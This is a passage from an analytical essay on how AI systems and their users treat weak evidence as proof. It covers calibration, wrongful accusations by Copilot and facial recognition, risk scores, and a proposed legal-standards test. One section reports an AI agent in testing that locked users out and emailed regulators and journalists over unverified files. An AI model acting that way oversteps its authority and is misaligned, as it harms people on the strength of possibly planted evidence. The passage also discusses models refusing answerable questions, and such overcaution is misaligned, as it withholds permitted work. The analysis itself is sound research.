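Training on either set of cases improved ranking on the other, but training on exam cases made the confidence estimates for hospital admissions worse than no training. The model was right on about half of the exam cases and four fifths of the admissions, so it had probably learned to expect too many failures. Rescaling its confidence using a sample of labelled cases from the new setting could correct this without changing the ranking, but few companies have hundreds of fraud investigations with known outcomes to use as a sample.

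Evidence from a different kind of training suggests that explanations may help. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic on older Claude models. Training a model directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved its behaviour on that test but not in separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though in the test the model faced the dilemma itself instead of giving advice. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act and why also helped.

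By analogy, legal training examples should explain why a verdict follows, not just state it. For the invoice file, the reasons could be that unrelated people often share a surname, that nobody has checked whether the supplier did the work, and that a false accusation would damage the employee's reputation. These reasons apply equally to a company's internal audit, but the name of a criminal offence may not.

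The analogy is uncertain because Kutasov and colleagues studied how models behave, not how well they judge evidence. Jack Lindsey (2026), in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update*, also writes that alignment training, meant to make models behave as intended, "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. A model could likewise learn to be careful when a file contains words such as "defendant" and "verdict", but still accuse suppliers without enough evidence when given an ordinary spreadsheet. Any trial of the proposal should therefore include files with no legal vocabulary and compare training with and without the explanations.

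### Avoiding blanket caution

The most serious practical objection to such training is that it may make a model reluctant to conclude anything. This happened to some extent in Bi and colleagues' experiment, where training reduced overstatement but also made the model leave more solvable cases open. Kalai and colleagues' rule offers limited protection because abstaining never loses points. For a model whose confidence is unreliable, abstaining on everything can be the safest option.

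Lei and colleagues address this by putting a price on needless refusals. In their scoring, a correct answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, and refusing an answerable question loses R points. For an answerable question, a model should answer when

p ≥ (L − R) ÷ (1 + L)

If the scoring deducts 10 points for a wrong answer and nothing for a needless refusal, the threshold is 10/11, as before. If a needless refusal loses 2 points, the threshold falls to 8/11, or about 73%. On a test where half the questions are answerable, a model that always refuses would average 0.5 points per question under the first rule and −0.5 under the second.

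The penalty for refusing therefore changes the standard of proof as well as discouraging needless refusals. At R = 10, the threshold would be zero, and the model should answer every answerable question however unsure it is. For accusations against people, it is probably better to keep the criminal threshold in the reward and prevent blanket caution through the choice of cases. The training set would need many files in which the evidence clearly proves the claim, and developers would reject any version of the model that missed too many of them. Such a model seems possible, at least on questions like those in its training, because Terven and colleagues' selector gave more correct answers than the confidence filter without making more errors.

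## Cases where a system's suspicion was taken as fact

Most experiments end when the model gives its answer, but reports from real deployments also describe what people did with the answer. Some of the deployed systems recognise faces or objects, or calculate risk scores, and are not language models, but their users also had to decide how much an output proves.

### A reporter's byline

In 2024 the German journalist Martin Bernklau typed his name and location into Microsoft's chatbot Copilot to see how it presented his articles. Copilot described him as an escapee from a psychiatric institution, a convicted child abuser and a conman who preyed on widowers. Bernklau had covered the trials for these crimes as a court reporter.

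In Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), Simon Thorne, a lecturer in computing, presumes that Copilot's training text included the articles, so that Bernklau's name often appeared near words for these crimes. This fits Wang and colleagues' finding that models are more confident about names that often appear together. Copilot can also search the web, so it may instead have misread the articles while answering. Either way, a byline is a poor reason to suspect someone of a crime, because it names the reporter, who is almost never the defendant.

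Thorne describes a similar case in which ChatGPT gave a journalist the false information that a gun-rights group had sued the radio host Mark Walters for embezzlement. Walters had never worked for the group. Microsoft responded to Bernklau's case by adding an automatic reply that explains the mistake, but this corrects the record only for his name. The models themselves made these errors, and both models are now old.

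### A face on a fake identity card

In the summer of 2025, police in and around Fargo, North Dakota, were investigating several bank frauds. Surveillance video showed a woman using a fake military ID to withdraw thousands of dollars, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026). Police in neighbouring West Fargo ran the photograph from a fake ID through Clearview AI, which searches billions of pictures collected from the internet. The search returned a "potential suspect" who resembled Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee. Sottile's CNN report, *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*, says the West Fargo police shared this result with Fargo police but did not have enough evidence to charge anyone themselves.

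Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, later said his detectives had wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also submitted surveillance photos of the woman in the bank, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). WDAY Radio's *Fargo Police chief announces changes to policy, procedure regarding artificial intelligence* reports that they also assumed the ID was the one used in a Fargo fraud on 9 May. A detective compared the video with Lipps's driving licence and social media photos, and a judge signed an arrest warrant on 1 July.

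Lipps, who says she had never been to North Dakota, spent more than five months in jail. Her bank records then showed that she had been in Tennessee when the frauds took place, and in December the detective, the prosecutors and the judge agreed to dismiss the charges. The match may not explain all of her time in jail, because ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reports that Tennessee held her for several months while it resolved alleged probation violations in an unrelated matter.

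The software's match may have been correct. Whoever made the fake ID could have copied a photo of Lipps from social media, so a correct match wouldn't prove who went to the bank. The accusation also depended on the woman carrying the ID being the woman pictured on it, and Zibolski himself pointed out that this doesn't follow from a match.

The detective's comparison was a weaker test of that step than it seemed. Clearview had picked Lipps out of billions of pictures because she resembled the photo on the ID, and a fraudster has good reason to choose an ID with a face like her own. So even if Lipps was innocent, she was likely to look somewhat like the woman in the video. Her complaint lists differences in build, facial features and tattoos. Checking where Lipps had been on the days of the frauds would have been far more useful.

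The police have not cleared Lipps. Prosecutors can refile the dismissed charges, and in March 2026 Zibolski said his department still did not know who was involved. In September Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that the city denies her allegations and has asked the judge to dismiss the case.

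### A cancelled gun alert

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, was sitting outside the school with friends after football practice and had been eating Doritos. The school's cameras feed into Omnilert, software that scans for objects resembling guns. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives a timeline of the incident.

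| Time | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues an alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | School safety staff and a police representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

Allen told The Baltimore Banner that police pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him. They found the empty bag. A state inspector general later concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of his hand as he held an object near his hip. The principal had enlarged the image on a phone and missed the cancellation message.

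The software made a mistake, which the people assigned to check it corrected within two minutes. The later errors came from the notification system and from people who passed on the original alert. By the time officers set out, the report of a possible gun in an image had become a report of a person with a weapon. The inspector general also found that the school district loses control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

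The inspector general found no racial bias, reasoning that the software detects objects and does not use race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather disputes the finding. The inspector general's reasoning is incomplete, because a system can make more mistakes about one group even if race is not an input. Comparing false alarm rates between groups would be a better test of bias.

Allen and three other students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials in November 2026. Matthews (2026) reports in *What is Omnilalert?* that their complaint alleges the software had put the probability of a gun at 90%. But the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded to the district required a call to the police. At those rates, 10,000 flagged objects would lead to 400 forwarded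 alerts, of which fewer than four would require a call to the police.

These figures do not give the software's error rate, because some alerts involved replica guns or objects that deserved a closer look. But if many of the forwarded alerts had scores near 90%, those scores were badly calibrated. With a higher alert threshold, the software would raise fewer false alarms but miss more real guns. A lawsuit in Nashville alleges that Omnilert failed to detect a gun before a fatal school shooting in January 2025, but no court has yet established this. Two University of Virginia researchers object in The Conversation's *How AI can lead to false arrests and wrongful convictions* that vendors or agencies usually set such thresholds out of public view.

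### Why the cases do not give an error rate

ACLU of Georgia's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* lists people, including Lipps, whom police wrongly arrested after relying on facial recognition. The list shows that the failure recurs, and individual reports can trace it from a search result through a detective and a judge to a jail. But without the number of searches police ran, the list can't show how often searches lead to wrongful arrests.

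The known cases probably also leave out people who couldn't prove the system wrong. Lipps had bank records to show where she was, but someone who paid in cash might have had no such proof. Correct matches rarely make the news either, so the cases could make the risk look lower or higher than it is. Estimating the error rate requires a complete log of alerts and their outcomes, or experiments like those that measured models' false guilty rates.

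### What a "high-risk" label is worth

US courts use scoring tools to help decide whether to jail defendants before trial. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates how often a label such as "high risk of violence" is correct. That depends on the tool's likelihood ratio and on the base rate, which here is the share of released defendants whom police arrest for a violent felony before trial. That share is between 2% and 5% in most places.

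Suppose the base rate is 3%, so that 30 of 1,000 released defendants will be arrested for violence. A tool labels 12 of those 30 as high risk, or 40%. It also labels 97 of the other 970, or 10%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4. Altogether it labels 109 people, and it is right about 12 of them:

12 ÷ (12 + 97) = 11%

The label is informative, since it raises the probability of arrest for violence from 3% to 11%. But a judge who reads "high risk" may well assume that violence is more likely than not, when eight out of nine people with that label would not be arrested for it. The invented rates of 40% and 10% are close to those Pollanen found for COMPAS, a widely used tool, in data from Florida.

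| Base rate | Probability after a "high-risk" label, with a likelihood ratio of 4 | Ratio needed for 50% | Ratio needed for 90% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 17% | 19 | 171 |
| 3% | 11% | 32 | 291 |
| 2% | 8% | 49 | 441 |
| 1% | 4% | 99 | 891 |

Pollanen estimates that current tools have ratios of about 2 to 6. Rescaling their scores would not raise these ratios, because it leaves the ranking of defendants unchanged.

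Uneven policing can make a high-risk label even less reliable. In one of Pollanen's invented examples, 3% of the people in each of two groups will offend, and the tool identifies 62% of them. Police watch one group more closely, so its harmless members collect more of the records that the tool counts as risk factors. A high-risk label is then right 64% of the time in the less-policed group and 11% of the time in the other. Among defendants in the Florida data who were not rearrested for violence, the tool wrongly labelled 14.2% of Black defendants and 4.9% of white defendants as high-risk. That fits the example but does not prove that policing caused the difference. An auditing assistant could have the same problem if it counted earlier queries about a supplier as warning signs, because even an honest supplier will accumulate queries if auditors check it often.

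The strongest objection to the calculation is that it uses arrests among people whom judges released. Judges try to detain the most dangerous defendants, so the base rate among all defendants may be higher. But doubling the base rate to 6% would raise the probability that a label is right to only about 20%. A prediction also differs from an accusation about a past act, and Pollanen uses the legal standards of proof only as a comparison. The proposed remedy is to print the numbers on the report, including a statement that the label is right about one time in nine.

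### Agents that report suspected wrongdoing

In Fargo and Baltimore, people passed on a system's suspicion, but an AI agent with access to email can do this itself. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, a report on the model's testing, describes scenarios in which the model came across serious wrongdoing by its users. If it had command-line access and its instructions encouraged it to take initiative, it often locked users out of systems or emailed journalists and law enforcement. In one test, it was working for an invented drug company, found plans to falsify a clinical trial's safety results, and wrote to US regulators.

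The evidence in that test looked strong because the files openly described the fraud. But Anthropic had made the files up, and the model contacted outsiders without verifying that the files were genuine. Anthropic warned that such behaviour could misfire when an agent has incomplete or misleading information. Someone who wanted to harm a colleague could plant a false memo.

Agrawal and colleagues studied when agents report suspected misconduct in *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?*, published in November 2025. Reporting rates varied widely between model families. Instructions to act morally raised the rates, while more complex tasks, additional tools and a detailed workflow lowered them. None of these changes adds to the proof of misconduct, so an agent's decision to report depends partly on how it is set up.

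Those findings do not show how little evidence an agent needs before it reports someone. In the invoice file, it would help to know whether an agent reports the employee as readily over a shared surname as over bank records showing the supplier's money reaching her account. Even a cautious agent could do harm at scale. If it wrongly reported one in every 1,000 honest files, it would make 100 false accusations in 100,000 honest files.

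### A model's output as evidence in court

American courts already require expert witnesses to show that the AI tools they rely on are reliable, but no clear rule covers other witnesses. The law professor Jeffrey Bellin gives the example of a police officer who testifies that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Bellin writes in his abstract, reproduced in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), that no rule of evidence squarely prevents this.

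A proposed federal rule would have held "machine-generated" evidence to the standards for expert evidence, which include sufficient data and a reliable method, properly applied. The proposal failed at the public comment stage, and the states have not agreed on a solution either.

Bellin would instead extend the definition of hearsay, which covers statements by people, to statements by AI. The officer generally cannot repeat in court what a bystander told him, because the other side cannot cross-examine the bystander. Under Bellin's proposal, he generally could not repeat what ChatGPT told him either. Courts could still admit some AI statements under the exceptions to the hearsay rule.

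The comparison with human witnesses is imperfect. A party can often avoid a hearsay problem by calling the bystander to testify, but nobody can put a model under oath. The party might need an expert to explain the system, which would bring back much of the rejected proposal. But a lawyer could run the model again with one fact changed, which is impossible with a human witness's original judgment. The hearsay exceptions would also need care, because an agent's daily reports on employees might qualify as routine business records even though producing them every day does not make them accurate.

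Neither approach would have kept Lipps out of jail. American rules of evidence mostly do not apply when a judge decides whether to issue an arrest warrant, and her case never reached a jury. Similarly, the employee in the invoice file could lose her job over an assistant's report that no court examines.

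## Building a test of models from legal standards of evidence

Before a company uses an auditing assistant, it can test whether the assistant accuses people on weak evidence. The company needs files for which it knows what the evidence proves, and a standard of proof for the assistant to apply. Nobody has run the test proposed below as a whole, but researchers have published most of its parts, including matched files, answers calculated by a rule, invented laws and separate measures of discrimination and caution. The new part is to state a standard and a burden of proof with every file, then check whether the model's verdict changes when they do.

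### What an existing legal test leaves out

*LegalBench* (2023), a large collection of legal tasks for language models, has one task on the law of evidence. The model reads an item of evidence and the issue in dispute, and decides whether the item is hearsay. *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives two examples. In the first, a witness testifies that her friend Susan told her Tom was in town, and a party uses this to prove that he was. The testimony is hearsay because its value depends on whether Susan was right. In the second, Arthur told Bill, in English, that he thought Mary had robbed the bank, and a party uses this only to prove that Arthur knew English. The statement is not hearsay because it shows that he knew English whether or not Mary robbed the bank.

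The task tests whether a model can apply a definition, but not whether it can judge how much Susan's remark proves or whether the remark would be enough under any standard. *LegalBench* includes only questions with objectively correct answers. It states that it does not help with tasks where "reasonable minds may differ", and whether evidence is sufficient is often such a question.

A test also needs separate scores for different kinds of item, as results on the hearsay task show. *Trace2Policy* (2026) reports on 14 items like Arthur's remark, in which nobody uses the statement to prove that it is true. Claude Opus 4.6 got 13 of them right without help. When it received a hand-written sheet explaining the definition and its common exceptions, it got only 7 right, because it called too many statements hearsay. Kimi K2.5 fell from 11 to 4. The same sheet improved results on ordinary hearsay,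 so an overall score would have hidden some of the decline. A second version of the sheet, written to fix this problem, raised the two models' scores to 14 and 12.

### Seven changes to the invoice file

The test items take the same form as the training items proposed earlier, except that a model answering "proved" must also name the fact that decided the question. Most items belong to a matched pair.

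| What changes | One version | The other version | Right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard of proof | Three independent cues, civil standard | The same file, criminal standard | Proved; not proved |
| Burden of proof | The supplier sues for payment and must prove that it did the work | The company sues to recover its money and must prove that the supplier did not do the work | The supplier loses; the company loses |
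| Independence | Five cues that an auditor observed separately | A clerk's remark and four documents that repeat it | Proved; not proved |
| Innocent explanation | The supplier pays the employee £500 a month | The same payments, plus a declared lease under which the supplier rents her garage for £500 a month | Proved; not proved |
| Irrelevant cue | The clerk's remark in a plain email | The same remark on official letterhead | The same in both |
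| Kind of evidence | 80% of suppliers in this category are fraudulent | An inspector who is right 80% of the time reports that this supplier is fraudulent | Depends on a stated rule |
| Tainted item | The file without an illegally obtained bank record | The file with the record and an instruction to disregard it | The same in both |

A program can calculate the answers for the standard and independence pairs if the files state the starting odds and how often each cue appears in honest and fraudulent relationships. With the invented figures used earlier, three cues put the probability of fraud at 75%, which meets the civil standard but not a criminal threshold of 91%. Five independent cues put it at 96%, while the clerk's remark and its four repetitions put it at about 25%.

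In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) used calculated answers to test whether models know when to act. They asked whether using a certain tool in a certain situation would be wise. For example, a humidifier helps a very dry room and harms a dangerously wet one, while an industrial dehumidifier does the opposite. The two tools and two rooms make four questions that require the same knowledge, so a model can't do well by knowing what a humidifier is for and ignoring the room. A fixed rule determines each answer from how much closer the tool brings the room to normal.

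Lawyers would have to label the files that read like ordinary documents, such as those in the pair with the garage lease. In that pair, the regular payments support the claim that the employee took a secret commission, under the civil standard, until the lease explains them. A third version would instead add a lease of the same length between two people unconnected to the case. This lease should not change the finding, so a model that drops the accusation whenever it sees another document would fail.

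In the burden pair, the evidence about the work is evenly balanced, so "not proved" would be correct in both versions. A model could give that answer without identifying who had the burden, so the question is which side wins.

Testers can easily produce many versions of the irrelevant cue. *FramingQA* (2026) turned the 94 hearsay items from *LegalBench* into 5,638 yes-or-no questions with different framings. For the invoice file, testers could vary the tone of the clerk's remark, its place in the file and the employee's name.

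The pair on the kind of evidence is a version of the bus problem. If half of the suppliers an inspector visits are fraudulent and he is right 80% of the time, his report that a supplier is fraudulent gives a probability of 80%, the same as the proportion alone. Since philosophers disagree about whether a proportion alone can prove anything, the test has to state a rule. In half of the items, the rule would be that a proportion is enough. In the other half, it would require at least one piece of evidence about the particular supplier. The pair then measures whether the model follows the stated rule, regardless of which theory of proof is right.

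The test can also vary the proportion. If it rises from 20% to 80%, the odds of fraud rise from 1:4 to 4:1, so the model's stated odds should also rise sixteenfold. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) made a similar comparison with models that judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text. When he changed the stated share of AI texts, models trained only on general text reacted too weakly, while most versions trained further as assistants reacted too strongly. An assistant with that tendency would rely too heavily on a supplier's category.

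### Testing an instruction to disregard evidence

The tainted item needs four versions of the file, one for each combination of including or omitting the bank record and the instruction. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) shows what can go wrong with fewer versions. In its experiment, models graded texts out of 5. Some prompts included an earlier grade, which the researchers had chosen at random, so it carried no information about the text. The table shows GPT-4.1's average grades for one text.

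| | No earlier grade | Earlier grade shown | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No warning | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Warning to disregard earlier grades | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

The warning raised all the grades but did not reduce the influence of the earlier grade. A researcher who had not tested the warning on its own would have compared 4.04 with 4.25 and concluded that the warning removed about half the effect.

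The same warning worked better when GPT-4.1 sorted commercial messages into three categories. Showing the model a wrong earlier label lowered its accuracy, measured against labels supplied by people, from 76.3% to 68.5%. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the wrong label appeared. Success on one task is therefore weak evidence that an instruction to disregard something will work on another.

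The reason for excluding the record should vary too, because jurors disregard unreliable evidence more readily than reliable evidence that the police obtained illegally. Some items would describe the bank record as probably forged, and others would describe it as genuine but obtained by breaking into the employee's email. The test should separately score whether a model obeys the instruction to disregard a genuine record, since obeying it can make the verdict less accurate.

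### Including cases that are proved

About half of the files should prove the claim under the stated standard, so that a model can't get a high score by always answering "not proved". Lei and colleagues give two examples of needless refusal by Gemini 3.6 Flash, the model with the best overall score in their test. Asked when a piece of evidence is hearsay, it replied that it could not answer, although the question has a standard answer. It also refused to identify what kind of drink a Stinger and a Lynchburg Lemonade are, although the text it was given described both as cocktails.

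Proved files should be as varied as unproved ones. Some would contain a confession or a bank transfer, while others would rely entirely on circumstantial evidence. If every proved file contained an obvious piece of direct evidence, a model could learn to look for that and ignore everything else.

### Measuring caution and discrimination separately

The test needs two error rates. The false finding rate is the share of unproved files in which the model finds the claim proved, and the missed finding rate is the share of proved files in which it does not. The false finding rate differs from the false guilty rate because a person may be guilty even if the file does not prove it.

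Suppose, using invented figures, that a model judges 100 files in which the claim is proved and 100 in which it is not. It finds the claim proved in 95 of the first group and 60 of the second. The tester then adds a warning to be careful about weak evidence, and these counts fall to 65 and 30. In a separate experiment, the tester trains the original model on matched files, and the counts are 90 and 20.

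| | Found proved, of 100 proved files | Found proved, of 100 unproved files | Accuracy | d′ | c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 95 | 60 | 67.5% | 1.39 | −0.95 |
| With the warning | 65 | 30 | 67.5% | 0.91 | 0.07 |
| After training | 90 | 20 | 85% | 2.12 | −0.22 |

The warning halves the false findings but leaves accuracy unchanged, because the model also misses 30 more proved cases. The last two columns separate these changes. As in the juror experiments, d′ measures discrimination. For the original model it is z(95%) − z(60%), or 1.64 − 0.25 = 1.39. If the files are arranged by how strongly the model rates their evidence, the proved and unproved files form two overlapping bell curves, and d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. At 1.39, the model would rate a random proved file above a random unproved one 84% of the time. That falls to 74%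 with the warning and rises to 93% after training.

The other measure, c, describes where the model sets its threshold:

c = −½ × [z(share of proved files found proved) + z(share of unproved files found proved)]

A negative c means that the model is quick to find claims proved, and a positive c means that it is cautious. The warning raised c from −0.95 to 0.07, so the model became much more cautious. With the warning, it judged 65 of the proved files and 30 of the unproved ones to be proved. If only its caution had changed, the first number would have been about 81, so the warning also made the model worse at telling the files apart. Training made it better at telling them apart and only moderately more cautious.

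The ability to distinguish proved from unproved claims matters most when the standard of proof is high. If a false finding counts ten times as much as a missed one, as in Blackstone's ratio, the weighted errors are 605 for the original model, 335 with the warning and 210 after training. A model that never found anything proved would score 100. With the best possible threshold for each model, the totals would be about 93, 99 and 67, so only the trained model would do much better than one that always answered "not proved".

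Real instructions often change caution more than discrimination. The New Jersey eyewitness instruction that Papailiou and colleagues tested had this effect on mock jurors. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found something similar in 13 models that had to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. The type of system prompt (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model) accounted for about 29% of the otherwise unexplained variation in the threshold for refusing, but only 8% of that in discrimination. The average d′ was 2.25 with a prompt to answer only when the evidence supports it, slightly below the 2.46 with a prompt to answer directly. The study tested responses to harmful requests, not to weak evidence, and the three strongest models were tested on only about 30 requests each, but the result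 is a reason to distrust a warning until its effects on both the threshold and discrimination have been measured.

Dong and colleagues showed that training can also move a model's threshold for answering "yes" without a significant change in discrimination. They altered a model's internal activity so that it answered "yes" more readily, then trained the original model to copy the altered version. Training on the correct answers improved discrimination and also moved the threshold.

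### When d′ can mislead

The formula for d′ gives an infinite result if a model finds every proved file proved. Gupta and Tanwisuth avoid this with a standard correction, which adds 0.5 to the number of files found proved and 1 to the total number of files. With this correction, a model that finds all 100 proved files proved counts as finding 100.5 of 101, or 99.5%.

The formula also assumes that the two groups of files vary equally in apparent strength, which may not be true. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models on factual questions and found unequal variation in all of them. Unproved files could easily vary more than proved ones, since some contain nothing suspicious and others fall just short of the standard. If they varied about 1.6 times as much, a change in caution alone could produce both the original model's results and those with the warning. The tester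 can check this by applying many thresholds to the probabilities that the model gives. This produces a curve of results for each condition and shows whether the warning moved the model along its original curve or onto a lower one.

The drop in d′ from 1.39 to 0.91 could also easily be due to chance. With 100 files of each type and independent judgments, it is only about one and a half times its standard error. The test would need about 320 files of each type to detect a real drop of that size four times out of five. Using the same files in both conditions should reduce that number somewhat.

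Rereading the same files doesn't make up for having too few of them. Kapetanovic and colleagues attempted 192,000 evaluations of only 20 texts, and they calculated their margins of error from the 20 texts.

### Checking that the standard changes the verdict

The invoice file has six versions, with zero to five independent cues, and the probability of fraud rises from 10% to 96% across them. The tester presents each version under each standard and records where the model switches from "not proved" to "proved". It should switch at three cues under the civil standard and at five under a criminal threshold of 91%. If it switches at three under both, it is not adjusting its threshold to the standard. If it switches at four under the criminal standard, it is raising its threshold, but not enough.

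This gives a more useful measure of the threshold than c, which depends on how difficult the files in a particular test are. Dong and colleagues used their calculated scores in the same way and found that, across 44 models, the answers depended on whether a tool would help but hardly at all on how much. A model with this weakness might notice that the cues point towards fraud but react much the same to three cues as to five.

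They also checked whether models that seemed cautious simply preferred the word "no". They reversed the question, asking whether using the tool would be a mistake, and found that this preference explained most of the caution in four of 16 models. The other 12 remained cautious. To control for this preference in the invoice test, half of the questions could ask whether the company has proved its claim, and the other half whether it has failed to prove it.

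For each remaining pair, the effect of the cue is the change in the share of "proved" verdicts between the two versions. Letterhead should have no effect, while replacing five observations with one repeated remark should have a large effect. The tester would also ask the model about each cue in a separate conversation, because Zhang and colleagues found that models can identify the better source and still not rely on it.

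### Invented rules

A model may have learned the legal standards so well that it repeats familiar answers without applying the rule in the prompt. The test material may also have been in its training data. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026) found that this can inflate scores on tax law.

American states sometimes answer the same legal question differently. In *Using Differences in State Law to Test Whether LLMs Reason or Remember*, Doyle and Tucker (2026) used these differences to separate reasoning from memory. They covered damages, hearsay and agreements not to work for a competitor. In each area, they compared a rule that most states follow, a rule that few follow and an invented rule. They wrote 8 to 12 sets of facts for each area in which the choice of rule changes the outcome.

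Models did best on the majority rules, worst on the minority rules, and in between on the invented ones. If they had simply applied the rule they were given, its popularity should not have mattered. Doyle and Tucker suggest that common rules interfere with uncommon ones that contradict them. It is less clear why invented rules, which also contradict the common ones, caused less trouble. They may have been easier to apply.

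Co and Konuganti found a similar result in chess. In *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, they used a variant in which a capture also destroys the neighbouring pieces, and chose 200 positions where the best move in ordinary chess is a serious blunder in the variant. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 lost 2.1 to 4.6 times as much of their winning chances under the variant's rules as under ordinary rules.

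For the invoice file, one invented rule might require a probability of fraud above 80% and at least one document that neither the accuser nor the accused wrote. Another might require only a probability above 60%. Suppose the file contains four independent cues that together make the probability of fraud 90%, all recorded by the auditor who made the accusation. The claim fails under the first rule, because the file has no document from anyone else, but succeeds under the second. Remembering what courts usually require doesn't help a model here, because the rules are invented.

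### Records of each inference

A model can reach the correct verdict for a bad reason, so the answer key should also contain the reasoning. Shen, Xu and colleagues (2025) developed a suitable format in *A Law Reasoning Benchmark for LLM with Tree-Organized Structures*. They turned 453 Chinese court cases into diagrams that connect each piece of evidence to the fact it supports, and those facts to the final conclusion. The diagrams also record the general beliefs about the world that each step relies on.

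They illustrate the value of this with an English murder trial, in which the question was whether Edith Thompson had encouraged her lover, Freddie Bywaters, to kill her husband. Someone who believes that older people tend to dominate may infer from the evidence that she did, while someone who believes that women are not inclined to dominate may infer from the same evidence that she did not. Writing these beliefs down makes it easier to notice that both are poor grounds for a verdict.

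The models in this study attached far too much evidence to facts, even where no real inference connected the two. Only about one in ten of the items GPT-4o attached matched the annotators' choices, and it found only a fifth of the items they had chosen. The matching was strict and the models are old, but an auditing assistant that did the same would produce long lists of evidence that gave little support to its claims.

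In the invoice test, a "not proved" verdict would earn full credit only if the model also named the missing link. Shah and colleagues scored their test of outdated citations this way. A model that objected to a citation got credit only if it said that a newer document had replaced the cited one. The verdict and the reason should have separate scores, because a model may reach the right verdict without explaining it well.

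Even carefully matched items can contain accidental signals. Before testing any model, the tester should run simple programs that are given only a file's length or vocabulary, as in Chen and colleagues' audit, and repair any items these programs can solve. Shah and colleagues matched their documents on titles, dates and length, but found only after the experiment that they had missed another difference. Where the titles were nearly identical, a replacement typically repeated much of the old document's summary (similarity 0.80), while an update did not (0.17), so the models could have used this resemblance as a shortcut.

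### Files with no legal vocabulary

Some items should apply the same structure outside the law. In one file, a pump fails at a water plant, and five sensors separately record signs of a worn bearing. In the matched file, one sensor records a sign and four systems copy its reading. Under the instructions, the model should name the bearing as the cause only if the probability is above 91%. The instructions contain no words such as "guilty", "evidence" or "verdict".

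In *A psychometric approach to decision-making thresholds across legal and societal domains*, Hartsough, Ginther and colleagues (2025) ran a comparable experiment with people, using legal decisions, non-legal decisions and a visual task with moving dots. In all three, people required more evidence for proof beyond a reasonable doubt than for a preponderance of the evidence. They also required more evidence in legal cases than elsewhere, even when the consequences of a mistake were equally serious. If models do the same, an assistant that is careful with court files could be less careful with an ordinary ledger, so the test should report a separate threshold for each setting.

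The test also needs to report discrimination separately. After Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled news texts to a model's training, the model became better at recognising AI writing in newspaper articles and textbook summaries, but its answers on chat messages became worse than chance. A single score for all three types of text could have hidden this difference.

### Objections to the design

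Experts may disagree about what a file proves, which would make the answer key unreliable. Even when they agree, their view may not be the right key. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) asks whether models should be measured against what human judges do or against formal compliance with the law, and notes that judges' opinions do not always give their real reasons. The calculated files avoid this problem because their answers follow from the stated figures. For the others, several lawyers could label each file separately, and only the files they all agree on would count towards d′. Leaving out the disputed files makes the test easier than real work, because they are probably the hardest. The tester should report how many files were disputed and publish the model's answers to them without grading them.

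Some courts have put numbers on standards of proof, although a lawyer might also object that courts avoid doing so. Seltzer, Canan and colleagues (2016), in *Legal Standards by the Numbers*, describe *In re As.H.*, in which the only evidence against the accused was an eyewitness. The court held that a certainty of "seven or eight" was not enough, relying partly on a 1971 survey in which judges put reasonable doubt higher than 70% to 80%. Seltzer and colleagues then asked trial judges across the United States to express six legal standards as percentages. Pi and colleagues go further and urge courts to tell jurors what percentage of certainty they need.

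Lazic points out that the choice of percentage is a matter of policy, but the test can state the standard as a percentage in half of the items and in words such as "firmly convinced" in the rest. The tester can then work out what percentage the model attaches to the words by comparing where it switches to "proved" in each half. A company that writes its policies in words would want to know this.

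Legal rules serve aims besides finding the truth. Linna and Linna point out that the usual burden of proof has exceptions for weaker parties such as consumers, and that courts can consider how hard it is to prove that something did not happen. That difficulty arises in the second version of the burden pair, where the company has to prove that the supplier did not do the work. A model trained to copy such exceptions could apply them where nobody intended it. The test avoids this by stating the burden in every item and never asking which burden would be fair. Because of this objection, the test takes from the law only the practice of fixing a standard and a burden in advance, not the choice of which ones to fix.

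The last objection is that a plain calibration test would be simpler and might be enough. But if half the files in a test are proved, a model that gives every file a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated and has a d′ of zero. Cacioli notes more generally that common measures of calibration error mix the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones with a tendency towards confidence or caution.

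But the objection is partly right. If a model's probabilities are well calibrated and also separate strong files from weak ones, a program can apply any threshold to them, and the model does not have to understand the standard. Such a system would handle the standard and independence pairs without any knowledge of law. It would still need instructions for the burden of proof, the bare proportion and the tainted bank record, because those answers depend on a rule as well as on how likely the claim is to be true.
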